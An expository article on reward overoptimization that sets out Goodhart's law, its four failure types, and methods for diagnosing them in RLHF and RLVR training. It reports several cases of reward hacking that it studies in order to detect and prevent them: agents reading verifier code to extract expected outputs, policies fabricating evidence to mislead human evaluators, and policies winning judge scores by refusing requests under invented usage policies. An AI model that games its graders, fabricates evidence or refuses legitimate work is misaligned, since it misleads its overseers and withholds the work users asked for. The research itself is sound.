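# Telling apart the causes of reward overoptimization: noise, extreme values, non-causal features and adversarial behaviour

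## Four ways a reward signal can fail

Reward overoptimization is a failure in AI training in which a system's score on some measure of quality keeps rising while the quality itself stalls or falls. It happens because developers want results they can seldom measure, such as helpful answers or working software, so they train on something easier to compute, such as another model's prediction of which answer people would prefer or the outcome of an automatic test. The result they want is called the *true reward*, and the score that training increases is called the *proxy reward*. The underlying problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control.

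Goodhart's law covers four kinds of failure. A proxy can mislead because its errors are random, because it stops working at unusually high scores, because it rewards something that merely correlates with quality, or because an agent with its own aims has learned to exploit it. These failures can look alike on a training curve, but identifying each one takes different evidence, and each may need a different fix.

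### How training raises a proxy reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Second, they collect comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers, and train another model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. Third, the original model, now called the *policy*, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

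Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a newer method, keeps the same loop but replaces the reward model with a *verifier*. A verifier is an automatic check that marks an output right or wrong, for example by comparing a final answer with a known solution or by running unit tests on a program. Neither method uses the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a reward model reduces context-dependent preferences to a single number, and that a test suite checks only some of what a program has to do.

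Developers track how far training has moved the policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the *base policy*, the same model before this training. One samples outputs y from the trained policy π, takes the logarithm of how much likelier each is under π than under the base policy π₀, and averages:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over y from π of [log π(y) − log π₀(y)]

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A value of zero means that the trained and base policies behave identically. At 10 nats, the trained policy is typically about 22,000 times more likely than the base policy to produce the outputs it gives. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty proportional to KL from the reward to keep the policy close to the base policy. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models dropped this penalty as their training runs grew longer and the reward became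 less prone to overoptimization.

Optimization can also happen without training. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n answers from a fixed policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The resulting KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that grows slowly, from about 6 nats for n = 1,000 to about 10 for n = 60,000. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to decrease. Reinforcement learning can also make a policy regularly produce outputs that were once almost impossible, whereas best-of-n can only return answers that the base policy already produces occasionally.

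The typical curve of overoptimization comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To avoid paying for many human judgments, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the true reward, trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, and optimized against the proxies. The gold score rose at first, peaked, and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Wahi uses this pattern as a test, identifying overoptimization when proxy reward rises and independently assessed performance falls from one optimization step to the next. The test misses exploits that raise proxy reward without lowering performance. In one production system, a prompt change made the system's rationales use vocabulary that an AI judge favoured, which raised their pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not change the system's precision in identifying defects.

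Some errors in a proxy are harmless. A proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward gives every answer the wrong score but still ranks them all correctly. Errors do harm only when they correlate with which outputs optimization favours.

### The mechanisms and their models

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2017 that this can happen in at least four ways. His short models, as given in MIRI's *New paper*, use V for the true goal and U for the proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) added formal versions, in which a "regulator" who cannot observe the goal admits only states of the world whose metric exceeds a threshold. In these versions, optimizing harder means raising the threshold. In AI training, the regulator is the developer and the states are the policy's outputs.

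*Noise-driven failure*, which Garrabrant calls "regressional Goodhart", occurs when U = V + X, where U is the proxy, V is the goal and X is random error. Selecting the outputs with the highest U selects partly for high V and partly for high X, so V turns out lower than U. Gao and colleagues show that if V and X are independent and normally distributed, each additional point of U brings on average Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) points of V. When the two variances are equal, V therefore rises on average by half as much as U. In Garrabrant's example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well as the best player, who is 6'3". Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable because it occurs with any inexact metric.

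In *extreme-value failure* ("extremal Goodhart"), the proxy U is a good guide over the range where people observed it, but the relation breaks down when U is very large. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk. This failure can happen in two ways. The proxy may be an oversimplified fit, like a straight line through a short stretch of a curve, that omits terms which matter only outside that stretch. Or the relation itself may change at some threshold a, so that V = U + x below it and V = U + y above it. Garrabrant also illustrated the failure geometrically. Suppose U and V are correlated within a disc, no points are possible outside it, and we select the point with the highest U among k random points. At first, increasing k raises both U and V. When k is enormous, the selected point is at the edge of the disc where U is greatest, and V is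 close to zero there because the boundary, rather than the correlation, now determines V.

*Causal failure* ("causal Goodhart") depends on how the proxy U is raised. If the goal V causes U, or a third factor causes both, the two correlate, but raising U in a way that bypasses V leaves V unchanged. Someone who takes up basketball to grow taller makes this mistake. In the formal version, the regulator may intervene on the shared cause, on a link in the chain between goal and metric, or directly on the metric, as a teacher does by altering grades.

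*Adversarial failure* ("adversarial Goodhart") involves a second party, an agent A with a different goal W. Knowing that the regulator selects for U, the agent arranges for high U to coincide with high W, as when aspiring professionals lie about their height. In one formal version, the regulator's metric is its goal plus an error X, and the agent's metric is its own goal multiplied by X. If X is independent noise centred on zero, the agent's metric has no correlation with its goal across all possible states. Among the states the regulator selects, however, X is mostly positive, so the agent's metric and goal are positively correlated. Manheim and Garrabrant treat "cobra effects" separately, because there the regulator creates the incentive by rewarding the agent according to the regulator's metric. The name comes from a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on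 dead ones.

### Long answers from every direction

Longer answers are among the best-known by-products of RLHF. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) compared models with and without reinforcement learning in three settings, and in two of them the improvement disappeared when comparing only outputs of similar length. Answers also grow longer in newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training Qwen3-8B with a standard algorithm doubled its average answer length on one benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, while a variant that rescales rewards to curb length achieved comparable or better gains with answers of 1,178 tokens. Much of the extra text therefore did not improve quality as that benchmark measures it, though this result does not explain why training produced it.

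Random error alone could make answers longer. Length is sometimes part of quality, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes prompts on which annotators favour the longer response. A sound but noisy reward model will therefore lengthen some answers, and they will improve by less than their scores suggest. Noise can lengthen answers even where length is worthless, if the errors vary more on long texts, which offer more to misjudge. This departs a little from the simplest model, where the error is independent of everything else. For example, the errors might be normally distributed and average zero at every length, with a standard deviation of one point for short answers and two for long ones. About one short answer in 740 and one long answer in 15 would then get an undeserved bonus of three points or more, so best-of-n would return long answers far more often than their quality warrants.

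In the extreme-value failure that Gao and colleagues sketch, the longer answer was always the better one in the training data. The reward model extrapolates that longer answers are better at any length. Optimization then pushes the policy to write answers longer than any in the data, to lengths where more text adds nothing.

They also use length to illustrate the causal type. Suppose that informative answers tend to be both long and good. The reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and a policy can then raise its reward by writing longer answers that are no more informative. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates this. Human preference depends on content alone, length and content share a common cause, and the reward model observes length exactly but content only through a noisy measurement. An ordinary regression gives length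 a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect is zero, so padding raises the reward without improving the answer. When Garrabrant set out his types in 2017, he could think of no good AI example of the causal one and expected that most AI systems would not run into it, but reward models fitted to human comparisons have since provided an example.

Adversarial behaviour requires a policy with an aim of its own. For example, a policy that aims to get unfinished work accepted, and has learned that its grader credits length and checks long reports carelessly, would pad its reports on purpose. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to behave this way and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. Coding agents now have at least some of the means to exploit a grader deliberately. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) study recorded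 runs in which some agents read the verifier's source code to extract the expected outputs, though the prompts had told the agents to look for exploits.

The answers alone would show the same padding in every case, and even a fuller record may not identify the cause. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model, describes reward models that scored longer outputs above potentially better concise ones. Checks made before training frequently failed to prevent this bias from emerging during training. An extreme-value failure would produce this pattern, since training reaches outputs that the earlier checks did not cover. A causal failure would also produce it if the policy took a while to find the flaw.

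### Objections to the taxonomy

These four may not be types of one thing. An online commentary, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that noise-driven and extreme-value failure, and perhaps causal failure, are defined statistically, while adversarial failure is defined in terms of agents. This makes it hard to show that the categories exclude one another or cover every case, though the commentary's author came to think that this may be the best anyone can do. Manheim's reply argues that every failure involving several agents is really one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If he is right, "adversarial" describes whether something broke the link between proxy and goal on purpose, while the other labels describe how the link broke. A policy trying to fool its grader can exploit noise, extreme values or features that do not cause quality,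 so evidence of any of these does not show whether the failure was intentional.

Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* classifies failures without referring to agents. It sorts them by which part of a causal diagram someone got wrong: its structure, the functions along its arrows, or the distribution of its random terms. Adversarial failure becomes one of many cases in which the environment differs between learning and acting. This is tidier, but it loses a distinction that matters for diagnosis, because developers who face an opponent that adapts to each repair are in a worse position than those who face ordinary drift.

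The online commentary also finds the adversarial category too broad, which is a reasonable complaint in reinforcement learning. Training rewards the policy according to the metric, which is how a cobra effect begins, so on a loose reading every RLHF run would qualify as adversarial. Belenky and colleagues come close to that reading. They define adversarial failure as an optimizer actively exploiting the gap between proxy and goal, and their example is a model that RLHF has made too agreeable. But as Wahi observes, an optimizer can exploit a grader's flaw without understanding it, just by keeping whatever scores well. To guide testing, the category must be limited to policies that pursue some other goal and use what they know about the grader to do so. Studies can also use the other labels for different failures. For example, Belenky and colleagues apply "regressional" to a correlation that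 degrades under hard optimization, which is closer to what Garrabrant meant by "extremal".

The border between noise and extremes is less clean than the models suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens it to the border between interpolation and extrapolation, with extremal failure bringing a sharp change in behaviour, often with little warning. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur, determines whether overoptimizing a proxy is merely useless for the goal or actually harmful. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, selecting harder on the proxy always helps somewhat on average. If the error is long-tailed, it may not, even though the relation between proxy and goal has crossed no threshold. A decline in true reward is therefore weaker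 evidence of a change of regime than it seems.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that if a proxy is as good a guide at high values as at low ones, its relationship to the goal hasn't collapsed, so noise-driven failure hardly deserves Goodhart's name. That seems a fair objection to the name. The category is still useful in practice, because a proxy that overstates progress is a different problem from one that has begun to reverse it.

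The types are also hard to separate because they "often occur together", as Manheim and Garrabrant put it. The length simulation already contains two of them, because the regression would have given length no weight if the reward model's measure of content had been free of noise. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute different parts of a single curve to noise and to extreme values. For a real training run, it often makes sense to ask how much each mechanism contributes.

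### What a signature has to do

When true reward falls while proxy reward rises, the proxy has failed, but any of several mechanisms could be the cause. To tell them apart, we need a *signature*, meaning a measurable result that at least one mechanism predicts and at least one other makes unlikely. Long answers are not a signature, since all four mechanisms can produce them. A true reward that lags behind the proxy is a poor signature, because Gao and colleagues expected causal failure to behave much like noise in their experiments. Changing the method used to raise the proxy may distinguish mechanisms that observation alone cannot. For instance, Garrabrant suggested that causal failure should go away when one merely samples outputs with high proxy values.

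Test results also depend on the policy. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on RLVR verifiers, a policy cannot exploit a verifier's error if it is too weak to produce the output that triggers the error. Llama-3.1-8B resisted *reward hacking* (earning proxy reward without doing the intended task) even when primed to hack, unlike Qwen models of similar size. A test that finds no hacking is therefore evidence only about that combination of policy and verifier, and the same verifier may fail when a stronger policy trains against it.

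## What to measure before and during a run

The evidence for diagnosing a training run has to come from that run. Much of it is easy to record during training, but nobody can reconstruct it later without the policy's intermediate checkpoints.

### What to record

Diagnosis starts with two scores for the same outputs: the proxy reward and a *trusted score*, which is closer to the true reward and is never used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures both every 20 steps while training with an AI judge that grades answers against a list of criteria. The current policy answers prompts unlike the training ones, and both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the answers. The gap between their scores shows how much the training judge overrates the policy. The share of criteria that the training judge passes but the stronger judge rejects shows how common the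 training judge's individual mistakes are.

Plotting reward against KL divergence from the base policy puts different runs on a common scale. Two runs of equal length can move very different distances from the base policy, so a run whose true reward has not fallen yet may have moved less. A remedy that only slows training therefore appears to prevent overoptimization when reward is plotted against training steps, but usually not when it is plotted against KL.

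If the grader passes or fails each output, developers also need its error rates. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as the share of incorrect outputs that a verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate as the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that if errors are random, both rates stay constant however the policy changes. If errors depend on some property of the output, they are *systematic errors*, and the rates can change as the policy learns to produce or avoid that property. In one of their arithmetic experiments, the verifier wrongly accepted answers close to the correct one, and its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. They estimated the rates from the 256 outputs that each training step generated anyway.

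A verifier's error rates on a fixed set of outputs can be misleading. The survey *Checking the Checkers* covers a study in which a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. The survey therefore recommends reporting both error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

Samples from the base policy show which reward errors training is likely to find. Egashira and colleagues drew 10,240 answers from a base model, counted how often certain three-token phrases occurred, and checked whether answers containing each phrase were better or worse than other answers to the same question. They then trained against verifiers that each wrongly rewarded one of these phrases. Rewarding a common phrase that accompanied worse answers made performance collapse, while rewarding a common phrase that accompanied better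 answers tended to make performance level off. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) applies the same idea to MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, by sampling programs from the base model before training and flagging those that pass the standard tests but fail a harder set, MBPP+.

### Choosing a trusted score

A trusted score helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the proxy's. If both are high for the same bad answers, they rise together and comparing them doesn't reveal the problem.

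| Trusted score | Cost | Errors it may share with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | High for every answer, and higher the more time people get | Human weaknesses that the reward model learned from human choices |
| Larger reward model or judge | At least one call to a large model per answer | Errors from common training data, labels or grading criteria |
| Harder tests | Mostly the one-off work of writing them | Misreadings of the task that affect both sets of tests |
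| Exact answer matching | Very little once reference answers exist | Wrong reference answers, and right answers reached by bad reasoning |

Human labels are not a fully independent check on a policy trained on human evaluations. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one. After RLHF against a reward model fitted to human evaluations, the evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The policy had barely become more accurate, but it had learned to cherry-pick or fabricate supporting evidence. Anyone using the quick labels as a trusted score would have seen progress. The failure was detected only because the questions had an answer key, which several readers had established without a time limit.

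A larger model can fail in the same way. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b both to label training data for smaller judges and to evaluate the policies trained against those judges. Some policies earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding a note that declared the refusal appropriate. The same strategy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, which had labelled none of the data.

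In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three leading models from different developers to avoid relying on any single model. The panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. During medical training against a weak judge, the panelrechecked the criteria that the judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint. The share that all three members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. This check takes three model calls for every criterion and prompt at every checkpoint, so the researchers also tried a signal that needs less computation. They sampled answers from the policy with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those answers were under the same policy without the criteria. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the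 panel's score.

The panel still shared the list of criteria with the training judge. Even when the policy was trained against a strong judge, graders using the criteria preferred it to the base policy, while graders without them preferred the base policy. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A trusted score from a better model is therefore not enough if it is based on the same criteria as the proxy.

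For tasks with checkable answers, harder tests are usually the best choice, though they also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the original MBPP tests accepted 15.3% of the base-model programs that extended tests rejected, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong. Exact matching in mathematics almost never accepts a wrong answer, but in one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, most often with unexpected formatting, notation or language. A matching score can therefore fall when a policy's formatting drifts during training, even if the true reward does not. For open-ended tasks, a small set of careful, untimed human judgments is probably more useful than a large set of quick ones, because the reward model has already learned to predict quick judgments.

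### Why judges cannot reveal an error they share

It would be convenient to do without a trusted score and compare several judges with one another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this cannot work in general. They split the score s that a judge gives an answer into three parts:

s = q + b + e

Here q is the answer's quality, which is the same for every judge. The offset b is the judge's leniency on that prompt, which is the same for every answer to it. The error e is the remainder, which averages zero over the answers to the prompt.

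Now take any function h that assigns a number to each answer and also averages zero over the answers to a prompt. Add h to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

(q + h) + b + (e − h) = q + b + e = s

The quality of the answers and the judges' shared error have changed, but the scores are the same as before, and so is every statistic calculated from them, including how much the judges disagree.

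Suppose half the answers to a prompt are long and half are short, all have a quality of 5, and every judge adds a point for a long answer and deducts one for a short answer. The long answers then score 6 and the short ones 4. The judges would give the same scores if they made no mistakes and the long answers had a quality of 6 and the short ones 4. Training on these scores teaches useless padding in the first case and improves answers in the second. Adding more judges would not help distinguish the cases, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between judges. To tell the cases apart, developers need either a measure from outside the panel of judges or an assumption about what form the errors take.

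### When noise looks like a shared error

An outside measure brings a problem of its own. Let the trusted score be t = q + n, where n is random noise with variance τ². The natural way to estimate a judge's error is to subtract the trusted score and the judge's offset from its score:

s − t − b = e − n

Every judge's estimated error contains the same −n. If the noise is independent of the judges' errors, it adds τ² to the covariance between any two judges' estimated errors, exactly as a shared error would. For example, suppose two judges make independent errors with variance 1, and the noise in the trusted score also has variance 1. The true correlation between their errors is zero, but the measured correlation is 0.5. Disagreement between the judges doesn't reveal the problem, because n cancels when one judge's estimated error is subtracted from the other's.

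Afrin and Shihab remove this artefact with a second trusted score. Let the two scores have noise n₁ and n₂, estimate judge A's error against the first and judge B's against the second, and average the product:

average of (e_A − n₁)(e_B − n₂) = average of e_A × e_B

The other products average zero if the two noises are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The method also works for a single reward model. Using that model as both A and B gives the variance of its error. In a simulation where the error of the panel's average score had a true variance of 0.625, the corrected estimate stayed within 0.002 of that at every noise level. With one trusted score, the estimate was too high by roughly the variance of the noise.

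Trusted scores with independent errors are hard to obtain in practice. If the two scores share an error with each other, part of the artefact returns. If they share an error with the judges, the subtraction cancels it and the audit misses it. Afrin and Shihab compared two candidate trusted scores from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two scores that both consist of quality plus independent noise should not correlate negatively, so at least one of them was measuring something else. The correction has therefore succeeded only on synthetic data. It is most credible when the trusted scores work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a judge, but that limits it to tasks with checkable answers. It also needs far more data than the 80 pairs of answers Afrin and Shihab used, which gave an upper bound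 on the error too loose to be useful. They estimated that a precise bound would require about 100,000 pairs.

### Choosing among answers to one prompt

Developers often summarize a proxy's quality by its correlation with a trusted score over all answers to all prompts. This correlation can be high merely because the proxy recognizes which prompts tend to get good answers. That ability does not help best-of-n, which chooses among answers to the same prompt. Nor does it help Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, which reinforces an answer according to how its reward compares with those of other answers to the same prompt.

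Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared GPT-5's scores as a judge with reference scores on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The correlation was 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Choosing the answer with the highest judge score achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. The judge also used only about 20 different values, so two answers to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time. Ties can lower the quality of the chosen answer. If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge ties them all, the expected quality of the chosen answer is about 0.74 rather than 0.90.

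In a further comparison, all five judges had a higher correlation overall than within prompts. The best, GPT-5.2, scored 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and captured 69.4% of the possible improvement. The overall correlation also depends on which answers are tested. Adding deliberately bad ones raised GPT-5's from 0.47 to 0.82 without making the judge any better at telling similar answers apart. In a pilot where all the answers came from one policy, as they do in training, the overall correlation was 0.70 but selection captured only 2.2% of the possible improvement. That last figure is very uncertain because the pilot had only 24 prompts. Landesberg did not train any policies, but the result suggests checking the within-prompt correlation before a run. Otherwise, a developer may blame a stall on overoptimization when the proxy could hardly rank the answers from the start.

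Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems, which only a record for each problem would reveal. *Checking the Checkers* describes training that used the model's own majority answer as the reference. Across three models, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% went the other way, while average accuracy held steady or rose.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

For a known exploit, developers can also record how often the policy uses it. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) define the *onset* of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs hack. They studied programming tasks with deliberate loopholes, one of which let the policy write the test function that graded its program. A higher hacking rate before training did not necessarily lead to an earlier onset. The order of the tasks, the learning rate and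 the number of outputs per task also affected the onset, and repeated runs with the same settings differed.

Their simulator, SimHack, tracks the probability that the policy will answer each task correctly, hack it or do something else. It learns from a few real runs how reinforcing one behaviour on one task changes the probabilities on the other tasks. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict the onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted order of the set-ups had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real order. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up did worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, presumably because onset varies so much between runs. Both methods had zero error on one set-up, probably because hacking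 never became dominant there. Without that set-up, the average errors would be about 12.9% and 26.9%.

The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model, so the simulator saves compute after a few comparisons. Deng and colleagues also used it to choose task orders that delayed onset in real training by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary ones. But it needs a detector for the exploit and reference runs on the same set of tasks, so it cannot be used to predict a loophole that nobody has noticed. Onset also does not always mean that true reward has fallen, because their detector counts even a correct program as a hack if the policy supplied it with a test function that was too weak. A run can therefore pass the 50% mark while many of its programs still work.

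## How true reward changes as optimization increases

Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to the rise and fall of true reward and linked the formulas' terms to different mechanisms. If these links are correct, developers could infer the cause of a failure from a plot they already have.

### The experiment behind the formulas

The gold model in this study was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons. It scored pairs of answers from the policy, and the higher-scoring answer was always labelled as preferred, which produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of them for testing and used the rest to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Because the labels followed the gold score exactly, any noise in the proxies came from imperfect learning rather than labelling errors.

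They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, both by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. They plotted the results against d, the square root of KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

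R is the gain in gold score over the base policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula by trial and error. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which cannot be right, but a version with a finite slope extrapolated much worse. Neither formula follows from a theory of how reward models fail.

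The formulas also describe averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the gold score of the answer ranked best by a small proxy fell and then rose as the number of answers increased, while its proxy score never fell. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

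### Where the peak falls

True reward peaks where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and the gain there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and the gain there is β exp(α/β − 1).

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. True reward then peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25 gives n ≈ 1,400 answers. The left side is only an upper bound on KL divergence, but Gao and colleagues used it to calculate d, so it still gives the right n.

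In this example, someone who stopped at n = 1,000 would see no decline. At n = 60,000 the gain would be 1.16, only 7% below the peak, and true reward would not fall back to the base policy's level until about 200 billion answers per prompt. Best-of-n can therefore be well past its peak without much visible harm.

Suppose that α = 1. For reinforcement learning with β = 0.5, the peak is at d ≈ 2.7, which is a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. Cutting β by 20%, to 0.4, moves the peak to 20.1 nats. For best-of-n, the same 20% cut, from 0.2 to 0.16, only moves the peak from 6.25 to 9.8 nats. The exponential makes the predicted peak for reinforcement learning very sensitive to small errors in the fit, so a developer who has seen only the rising part of the curve shouldn't put much trust in a forecast of where it will turn.

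KL also grows at very different rates in the two methods. In best-of-n, it grows roughly with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and both the improvement and the decline in true reward took more KL than in best-of-n. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between different methods, though it is a fair measure for comparing runs of the same method.

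### Linking the terms to mechanisms

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d. If noise were the only problem, the gold score would also rise in proportion to d, but less steeply, so they took the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of failure caused by noise. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot make the gold score fall, so they attributed the β term mostly to extreme-value failure. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which on this interpretation would mean they were more robust on unfamiliar outputs. Gao and colleagues expected causal failure to look much like noise, and they expected no adversarial failure because their models were too weak for it.

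This interpretation is plausible, but no experiment in the study tested it. Gao and colleagues varied the sizes of the proxy and policy, the amount of data, the KL penalty and the optimization method. They did not add a known amount of noise, or a known feature that does not cause quality, and check which term changed. One result does bear on adversarial failure. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, with about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. If the policy's own abilities had driven the exploitation, the larger policy should probably have exploited the proxy more. But this compares only two policies, both weak by current standards.

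The interpretation also has a mathematical problem in the case of reinforcement learning, because the split between the two terms depends on the unit of KL. Suppose we measure distance as d′ = cd for some constant c. Then log d = log d′ − log c, and the formula becomes

R = d(α + β log c − β log d′)

Switching from nats to bits moves part of the β term into the linear term, although the curve stays the same. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the linear term becomes 9% larger. The noise in a reward model can't depend on the unit used for KL, so the linear term can't be a pure measure of that noise. Also, log d is negative when d is below 1, so the β term at first adds to the gold score. The best-of-n formula has neither problem.

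Estimating the noise also requires a reliable slope for the proxy score, but Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that fitted the proxy scores satisfactorily. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for proxies of every size. Larger reward models are presumably less noisy, so on this interpretation all of the improvement would have to appear in the slope of the proxy score.

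Their expectation about causal failure holds only when the misleading feature is harmless. If a policy pads its answers without making them worse, true reward lags behind the proxy, as it does with noise. But if the padding replaces useful content, true reward falls, and the β term captures the decline.

The smoothness of the curve is not evidence for or against extreme-value failure, even though *Embedded Agency* associates this failure with sharp changes. If the proxy breaks down abruptly on every prompt, but at a different amount of optimization for each, the average over many prompts will still bend gradually.

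### Producing the curve on purpose

A better test is to build a proxy with a known flaw and measure how true reward changes as optimization increases. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues did this for extreme-value failure in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). They generated 60,000 answers to one summarization prompt and scored them with a proxy reward model. For most answers, they set the true reward equal to the proxy score. Among the highest-scoring answers, they made the true reward fall as the proxy score rose. Under best-of-n sampling, true reward then followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling as n increased. Best-of-n needs few samples to reach the faulty region. If the top 5% of answers are affected, the best of 14 comes from that region about half the time, and the best of 50 does so 92% of the time.

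Extreme-value failure is therefore enough to produce the curve, but other kinds of error can produce it too. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that true reward can grow without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the error is independent of the true reward and very large errors are as rare as in a normal distribution. The scores of two open reward models they examined were mostly consistent with the second condition. They concluded that true reward probably declined in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the first condition failed, with the size or direction of the error depending on the true reward. They could not rule out that OpenAI's reward models made very large errors more often.

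This kind of dependence covers much more than extreme-value failure, including some kinds of noise. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, true reward is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The proxy equals true reward except for answers within one point of the average, where it adds random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two. If we keep only answers with a proxy score of at least 1, their average true reward is about 0.74. If we raise the threshold to 3, the average drops to about 0.34, even though the noise is unbiased at every level of true reward. It drops because truly excellent answers are rare, and most answers that score this high are mediocre ones with large positive errors.

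Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, came closer to varying noise in a realistic setting. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons but randomly flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. Best-of-n caused almost no decline in the gold score when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but the score declined for nearly every proxy when 15% of the gold model's training labels were flipped. They interpreted the result with unflipped labels as failure driven mainly by noise, and the result with 15% flipped as a sign of more complex mechanisms.

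But in both cases the models were meant to differ only in the random flips, so the same manipulation produced both shapes. One possible explanation is that a reward model fitted to wrong labels develops systematic errors, which then count as true reward when that model is used as gold. If so, annotators' random mistakes can become systematic errors in the reward model. The proxies' accuracy did not explain the results either, since proxies with similar accuracy led to very different amounts of overoptimization.

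Developers can test Gao and colleagues' interpretation by periodically training a new reward model on fresh labels. If the interpretation is right, this should reduce the decline but not the noise. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that overoptimization shrank over successive rounds, with improvements levelling off after three. This fits an extreme-value explanation, but fresh labels could also correct a reward model that has learned to favour a non-causal feature.

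### The same curve without a reward model

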